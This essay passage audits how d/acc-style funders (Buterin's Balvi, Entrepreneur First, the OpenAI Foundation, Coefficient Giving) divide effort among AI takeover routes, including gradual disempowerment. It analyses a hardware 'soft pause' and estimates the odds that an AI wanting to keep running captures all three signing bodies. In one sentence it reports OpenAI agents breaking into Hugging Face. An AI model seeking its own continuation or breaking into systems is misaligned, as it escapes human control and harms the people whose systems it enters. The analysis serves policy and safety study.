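The result depends on whose effort the comparison covers. Buterin's essays and his fund, Balvi, are d/acc in the strict sense. *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) announced a programme at Entrepreneur First, a firm that helps people start companies. Clifford's term, def/acc, keeps defence and acceleration but drops decentralization and democracy. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit attached to OpenAI, and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, pay for much of the same work and run their own programmes. Criticism of Buterin's priorities should address his essays and Balvi, while a claim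 that the world neglects gradual capture has to count all of these funders and others.

### What the programmes pay for

Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push* reports that Balvi backed PVX-001, a Covid vaccine on its way to clinical trials in Australia, and that Buterin presented the vaccine as d/acc in practice. A cryptocurrency news site is a weak source on medicine, but the article is reasonable evidence of what Buterin counts as d/acc. Buterin's essay *d/acc* gives no total for Balvi's grants, so we can't work out from it what share of the fund goes to biology.

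Clifford set out five questions for founders. Three are about pandemics, cyberattack, and how to keep a shared sense of reality in a hostile information environment. The other two are about what would make a world with billions of capable AI agents go well, and what technologies could preserve human agency when AI is powerful. Something close to gradual capture was therefore within the programme's scope from the start. The announcement came before the first cohort, so it is evidence of Clifford's interests but not of what the founders built. Microsoft has also offered Entrepreneur First's start-ups cloud computing credits, which would not appear in a list of investments.

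The OpenAI Foundation is much larger. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor, who chairs its board, expected it to invest at least $1 billion within a year and listed children, biosecurity and the safety of AI models as the first concerns of its "AI resilience" programme. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the programme, added cybersecurity in *Resilience in the age of AI*. He says in a footnote that the economic effects of AI belong to the same agenda but get a separate programme because of their scale. *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, by Siddarth and Zaremba, describes that programme, which will pay for better economic statistics, help for workers, and trials of new taxes and public wealth funds. An audit of the "resilience" programme alone would therefore miss the Foundation's economic work.

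The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* describes the company's own programme of subsidised AI tools, training and technical support for water utilities, electricity grids, local governments and community banks. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a specialised biology model that the company offers to vetted developers and US government partners. One of its headings uses the phrase "defensive acceleration", but the company decides who gets access, which is the kind of central control that Buterin's version of the idea tries to avoid.

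Coefficient Giving invited proposals in 2026 for work that prevents engineered biological threats or improves the response to them. It has supported ProEquip, which works on stockpiling respirators for critical infrastructure workers, and Blueprint Biosecurity, which develops protective equipment and ways of disinfecting air. It also funds technical AI safety, and its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a total for 2024. Its closest match to gradual capture is a 2026 call for proposals on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), the call covers projects on understanding, governing and preparing for AI's effects on society.

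| Programme | Published amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Balvi | No total in Buterin's 2025 essay | Mostly biological defence, judging by his examples |
| Entrepreneur First | $125,000 for 8% of a company, plus $125,000 that converts into shares later | Defensive start-ups on any of Clifford's themes |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | More than $130 million in grants near completion | Biology, cybersecurity, model safety and young people, with no published split |
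| OpenAI Foundation, economic futures | An initial $250 million | Economic measurement, workers, taxes and public wealth |
| OpenAI, the company | $1 billion, in subsidised access and support | Cyber defence of essential services |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | More than $260 million over 140 or more grants, in a March 2026 copy of its page on Longterm Wiki | Catastrophic biological risks |
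| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $168 million in 2024 | Technical safety, security and building up the field |
| Coefficient Giving, effects of AI on society | Grants from under $100,000 to over $1 million | Research, governance and preparation |

These figures can't be added up to give each route's share. The biosecurity total covers many years, while the AI safety total covers one. OpenAI's billion is largely access to its own products, which may be worth more or less to a water company than OpenAI's price. The economic programme had named no recipients when Siddarth and Zaremba announced it, whereas the resilience grants were almost complete. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports more than $1 billion for all causes, which doesn't show how much it spent on takeover.

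The OpenAI Foundation is the only funder here with a published amount for both sides. If every dollar of the economic programme counted as defence against drift, drift would get $250 million out of $380 million, or 66 per cent, which is not far from the 78 per cent that Panel B wanted to spend on capture. If only a tenth of the programme affected whether control passes to AI, drift would get $25 million out of $155 million, or 16 per cent. Whether the Foundation neglects drift therefore depends on how much of the programme counts as defence against it.

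The table has no row for ARIA, the British government's research agency. Clifford has worked there, and Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, listed it among her affiliations, but these links are not evidence of how the agency divides its budget.

### Which routes the defences cover

The next table matches defences to the routes. "Main" means the defence is aimed at the route, "some" means it would plausibly make the route harder, and a dash means it has no clear effect. The entries are judgements based on how the funders and Buterin describe the defences.

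| Defence | Who proposes or funds it | Biological attack | Cyberattack | Planned capture | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, clean air, protective equipment, early detection | Buterin, Balvi, OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving | Main | – | – | – |
| Secure software and hardware | Buterin, OpenAI Foundation | Some | Main | Some | – |
| Testing and aligning AI models | OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving | Some | Some | Main | – |
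| Community Notes and other tools for checking claims | Buterin | – | – | Main | Some |
| Tools for deliberation and forecasting | Buterin | – | – | Some | Some |
| Liability for harm | Buterin | Some | Main | Some | Some |
| A "soft pause" of AI hardware | Buterin | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| AI as a tool, then closer links between brains and machines | Buterin | – | – | Some | Main |
| Economic measurement, help for workers, new taxes | OpenAI Foundation | – | – | – | Some |
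| Research on governing the effects of AI on society | Coefficient Giving | – | – | – | Some |

Secure software gets "some" under biological attack because Buterin's plan against a plague assumes the AI cannot hack every city's defences. Model safety gets a dash under drift because drift can happen even if every model does what its users ask.

Four organisations or people support the biological defences in the top row, which are things a laboratory can make and a building manager can install. The only "main" entry under drift is Buterin's long-term plan for people to work ever more closely with AI and eventually merge with it. His conference, d/acc Discovery Day, had speakers on biological, physical, cyber and information defence and on neurotechnology, but no separate category for economic and political institutions. The way d/acc's own supporters divide up their field therefore gives the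 charge some support.

Even so, d/acc has something to offer against gradual capture, since most rows have an entry under drift. Whether each of those entries should be rated "some" depends on how the proposal would work.

### Whether Buterin's proposals would slow gradual capture

In *d/acc*, Buterin objects to decentralized acceleration without defence partly because it has no good answer to humans as a whole losing power to AI. He wants people to be free from interference by others, including "superintelligent bots", and to have the knowledge and resources to shape their own lives. He also admits that in his first essay his ideas about superintelligence felt disconnected from the argument for defence. Each of his proposals can be tested by whether it slows drift, either by making firms and governments less eager to hand decisions to AI or by keeping them able to take decisions back.

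Buterin would make people legally liable for damage their AI causes. He prefers to start with users, who decide what the AI does, and expects this to favour AI that responds regularly to a person over AI that runs by itself. Many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to developers and to companies that offer AI as a service. Owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe would be liable too, which would give hospitals and power companies, for example, a reason to secure their machines.

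That would be a good defence against cyberattack but a much weaker one against drift, because a lawsuit needs damage and someone who caused it. If a thousand firms let software choose their suppliers, each may be acting lawfully and harming nobody.

Liability could even encourage delegation to software. Suppose a bank pays its staff £50 to assess a loan, and its software does the same job for £5. Staff mistakes cause an average of £4 of damage per loan, and software mistakes cause £10. Software saves the bank £45 a loan without liability and £39 with it, so the bank switches either way. If better software cuts the damage to £2, the saving with liability rises to £47. Liability gives the bank a reason to avoid errors, but no reason to keep people in charge once the software makes fewer errors than they do.

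Buterin likes liability because it doesn't depend on details that go out of date. He criticises California's SB-1047 bill for covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train, noting that DeepSeek trained a strong model for $6 million. But he accepts that liability would not restrain armies and others who are in practice above the law. Kulveit and colleagues worry particularly about automated armies, so this gap matters for drift as well as for attack.

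Buterin would carry out the soft pause, the emergency cut in computing power that he holds in reserve, through a chip in industrial AI hardware. The chip would stop the hardware working unless it received a weekly signature from each of three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would authorise every device, so nobody could quietly exempt an army or a favoured company. Consumer laptops would be exempt, and inspectors could check industrial machines at random.

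The rule that all three bodies must sign gives some protection against planned capture. Suppose an AI that wants to keep running has a 30 per cent chance of controlling each body. If these chances are independent, it controls all three less than 3 per cent of the time, and otherwise at least one body can refuse to sign. If the bodies rely on the same AI adviser, its chance of controlling all three could be as high as 30 per cent. The scheme works best if the three bodies take advice from different sources.

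The soft pause would slow drift for as long as it lasted, since firms cannot hand work to AI systems that aren't running. But the pause would do more damage the further drift had gone, and it would become too damaging to use before anyone had an obvious reason to use it. Assuming the work done by AI falls in proportion to the hardware, switching off nine tenths of the hardware in a country where AI does 5 per cent of the work would remove 4.5 per cent of all work, a severe recession. If AI did 60 per cent, it would remove 54 per cent, and the country might be unable to feed itself.

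Buterin also expects warning signs of catastrophic damage to trigger the pause. He reasons that a year of "wartime mode" can achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency. A population that feels prosperous while its influence declines is unlikely to be in wartime mode. A trigger suited to drift would need measurable limits agreed in advance, such as a maximum share of public decisions that officials can no longer overrule. The hardware scheme could use such a trigger, but Buterin doesn't propose one.

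**Voting, deliberation and forecasting tools.** Buterin supports pol.is, Community Notes and prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. These tools can help people notice a problem and agree on what to do. A prediction market could, for example, forecast how many government agencies will drop human review by 2030. It would work less well for forecasting whether humans have lost control, because someone has to decide the answer and pay the winners.

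The tools improve what people know and want, but drift weakens the link between what people want and what institutions do. A government that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes can ignore even a better poll. The tools would matter far more if a law required the government to act on the results. Without such a law, they mostly protect against persuasion, so the score of "some" under drift is too high.

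Deep funding, Buterin's newest mechanism for paying for public goods, comes closer to a real defence against drift, although he designed it for another purpose. Jurors answer a small random sample of questions that compare two projects, such as which of two pieces of software contributed more to a third. Anyone may submit an AI model that answers the rest, and the mechanism combines the models to match the jurors' answers as closely as possible. AI answers nearly all the questions, but the jurors' judgements determine which models count.

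People can correct this kind of delegation, and a loan office or a welfare agency could try something similar. It has not been tested at that scale, and it would fail if the jurors relied on the same AI models for their opinions.

### What others propose against gradual capture

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of work. The table compares them with the closest parts of d/acc.

| Proposal by Kulveit and colleagues | Closest part of d/acc | What d/acc lacks |
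|---|---|---|
| Measure how much influence people still have | Prediction markets | Regular figures on which decisions AI makes |
| Limit the influence of AI | Liability, the soft pause | Compulsory human oversight, limits on AI owning assets, taxes on AI revenue |
| Strengthen people's influence | pol.is, Community Notes, deep funding | Laws that people can understand, institutions that still serve people they no longer need |
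| Align whole societies, not just single AI systems | The eventual merger of people and machines | A research programme on economies and states |

The overlap is largest in the third row. Kulveit and colleagues also want forecasting tools, including prediction markets, and tools for cooperation and bargaining. They suggest "AI delegates" that argue for a person's interests at the speed of other AI systems, similar to Buterin's personal AI. But their warning that AI may already have shaped what voters want would still apply if a funder paid only for democratic tools.

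The largest gap is in measurement. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how much money AI spends without supervision, how much popular culture AI produces, and whether laws become too complicated for people to follow. None of this needs new technology, and a statistics office could begin with a survey.

The OpenAI Foundation's economic programme covers part of that gap. Siddarth and Zaremba want to know whether the gains from AI go to workers, firms, consumers, governments or owners of capital. Because these are all people or human institutions, such statistics would detect growing inequality well but a transfer of control to AI systems only by accident. Adding questions about who makes decisions and who can reverse them would improve the statistics at little cost.

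The programme will also study taxes on capital and public wealth funds like those of Norway and Alaska, which could replace wages but might leave people dependent on the state. A wealth fund would protect people better than a payment that ministers set each year if individuals owned its shares and a government couldn't easily take them back. Siddarth and Zaremba also want workers to have a say in how employers use AI, and citizens to have one in the institutions that manage the change. These proposals address drift more directly than the payments do, and their share of the $250 million will matter more than the total.

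As with Buterin's proposals, the more valuable the work that a limit on AI prevents, the stronger the reason to evade it. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, both for this reason and because countries compete.

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues for speeding up three groups of AI applications that might ease the competitive problem. Some would help people see dangers coming, through better forecasts and fact-checking. Others would help rivals cooperate, for instance by negotiating an agreement that companies or countries could adopt instead of racing. The rest would tackle particular risks, for instance by automating alignment research.

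They argue that a small gain in speed can matter a great deal if it changes the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose software that can run a company without people would arrive in 2029, and a reliable tool for negotiating limits on its use in 2030. Getting the negotiating tool 18 months earlier would give governments a chance to agree on limits before firms came to depend on the software. Funders can prepare by collecting data, designing interfaces that people will want to use, and persuading AI companies to reserve computing power for such tools. One organisation can do much of this alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology may need everyone to agree.

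Tools for cooperation address the reason Kulveit and colleagues give for expecting cautious firms and countries to lose. They would add to d/acc's own tools, which concentrate on agreement within a community. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue for building tools for cooperation but do not report that any have worked in a dispute between great powers. A government that lets an AI negotiate for it also hands over another important decision, so such a tool slows drift only if people understand the agreement and can refuse to sign it.

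### Four explanations for the skew

Some skew remains, because the most developed projects protect mainly against biological attack and cyberattack. There are four possible explanations, and each would produce a different pattern in the table.

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked people whether K appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. Most chose first, because words that begin with K are easier to think of, but K is more common as the third letter. A plague is similarly easier to imagine than the slow decline of a parliament, so it may seem more likely.

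Buterin's essay on d/acc cites a study in which people said they would pay about $80 to save birds, whether the number of birds was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. A funder who treated takeover routes the same way would pay about as much to stop one that accounts for 1 per cent of takeovers as to stop one that accounts for half.

If vividness explains the skew, money should follow dramatic dangers even when a duller project has an equal or higher score. Funding should also jump after an incident and fall back when the news fades. Clifford introduced def/acc with a vivid example, a book about a nuclear war that he says leaves readers asking how to prevent one. OpenAI announced $1 billion for cyber defence less than two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But it did so on the same day it announced Astra, its most capable model, when the danger from AI cyberattacks may have been rising.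 We can't tell from this announcement alone whether OpenAI was reacting to the break-in or preparing for future attacks.

Funders may avoid gradual capture because nobody knows how to stop it. If so, we would expect money for defences against attack to go mostly to building things, and money for defences against capture to go mostly to research and trials. The table fits this fairly well. Coefficient Giving has paid for respirators and air disinfection, but its funding call on AI's effects on society is about understanding and governing them. Siddarth and Zaremba want to turn proposals for taxes and wealth funds into testable designs. As the earlier examples showed, a sensible funder that believed capture was likely but hard to influence would also pay for research first.

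The explanation would be weaker if funders ignored cheap, well-understood measures against capture, such as a survey of automated decisions, or if they spent freely on defences against attack that nobody knows how to build.

Buterin openly prefers technologies that help people "thrive" as well as "survive". His examples include medical imaging, which could treat blood clots and also help connect brains with computers, and solar panels and batteries, which provide clean power and keep working when the grid fails. If this preference explains the skew, funded projects under every route should have everyday uses, and defences useful only in a takeover should lack funding.

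The soft pause fits this explanation, since it has no everyday use and none of the programmes above include it. Coefficient Giving's support for technical AI safety fits less well, though that work also makes ordinary products more reliable. The explanation doesn't account for a skew against drift in particular, because unemployment insurance and help with legal problems are as useful in normal times as air filters are. The OpenAI Foundation has also set aside more money for its economic programme than for its first resilience grants.

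Effort may go to defences whose success is easy to measure. Researchers can count infections and software flaws, but they can't easily count losses of control that never happened. If this is the main reason, projects with countable results should attract more effort under every route, and work on laws and institutions should attract little, even in biosecurity. Coefficient Giving recently appointed Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, to oversee its work on public policy, including US policy on AI. The effects of policy work are hard to measure, so the appointment is slight evidence against this explanation for that funder.

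The way deep funding measures value could affect d/acc itself, because it may divide money well within a route to takeover but badly between routes. Buterin chose comparisons between similar projects because people are bad at judging a project's value to all of humanity. A juror can reasonably say which of two air filters did more to cut infections, but comparing an air filter with a reform of company law is nearly as hard as judging the value of either to humanity.

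Biological defence has all four advantages, so its popularity is consistent with every explanation. Projects with only some of the advantages are more useful for distinguishing between the explanations.

| Project | Danger easy to picture | People know how to build it | Useful without a takeover | Results easy to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air filters in public buildings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
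| Missile defence | Yes | Partly | In a war | Rarely |
| Human appeals against automated decisions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The soft pause | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Institutions that serve people they no longer need | No | No | Unclear | No |

Air filters and appeals differ in only one column. Governments already run appeal systems, people wrongly refused a benefit would gain from them, and an auditor can count how often officials overturn the software's recommendations. If funders who care about takeover pay for filters but not appeals, vividness is the only one of the four explanations left. The comparison is imperfect because appeals do little against drift if officials defer to the software. A funder could address this by funding a trial in which officials sometimes receive deliberately wrong recommendations.

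There isn't yet enough evidence to run this test. The OpenAI Foundation's plans for giving workers and citizens a voice could include appeals, but the first projects were still to come when it published the plans. So far, tractability and everyday benefits fit the published programmes better than vividness does, though any of the four could be a factor.

### How the audit can go wrong

The number of rows or projects under a route doesn't measure the effort behind it, because that number depends on how the work is divided. The audit table has ten rows, but someone else could easily have written twenty. Splitting biological defence into vaccines, filters, respirators and disease detection would turn one row into four and make d/acc look far more devoted to biology, with no change in spending. Merging economic measurement with research on governance would make gradual capture look more neglected.

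Counting grants has the same weakness. A list of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants includes $427,900 to the University of Utah, $400,000 to Rutgers University, $141,222 to the Council on Strategic Risks, $86,981 to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and $7,500 to Effective Altruism UK for a networking event. The networking event is one of these five grants but received less than 1 per cent of the money. The Rutgers grant paid for international discussions on governing the life sciences, so even a grant labelled "biosecurity" may fund work on institutions.

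Labels also mislead about capture. A programme on AI and jobs may do nothing to stop control passing to AI, while one on cybersecurity may preserve the records people need to reverse a decision. To classify a project, the auditor should ask which step of a takeover it would make harder, and record the answer so that others can dispute it.

An auditor could count spending on general-purpose tools more than once. Secure software protects against cyberattack, supports biological defence and makes planned capture harder. If an auditor entered OpenAI's $1 billion under all three routes, the total would be $3 billion. A project's benefits may count under every route it affects, as in the earlier scores, but each dollar should count once. An auditor who needs a single figure per route could divide the money in proportion to the project's benefits under each, and show how a different split would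 change the result.

The OpenAI Foundation's announcements are easy to misread in a similar way. The $130 million for resilience and the $250 million for economic work appear to be part of the $1 billion or more that it expects to invest within a year. Part of that billion comes from a $25 billion commitment to resilience and curing diseases, so adding all four figures would count some of the money three times. OpenAI's own $1 billion for cyber defence is separate, although readers could easily confuse it with the Foundation's billion.

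An audit that counts only technology would make d/acc look worse than it is. Clifford distinguishes between "blunting the spear", which means banning or regulating a dangerous technology, and "strengthening the shield", which means building protection and is the focus of def/acc. But gradual capture involves no such dangerous technology, and most of the proposals against it are rules about who may decide, own or spend. Antitrust cases, labour law and limits on automated policing belong in the table if they would make a route harder, whoever pays for them and whether or not they involve a new invention.

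Counting law as defence can overstate the effort, because a proposal takes little work to write. The hardware scheme in Buterin's essay is relevant to all four routes, but it is an unfunded treaty design. A fair audit would list it with zero funding until someone pays for the chips, the inspectors or the negotiations.
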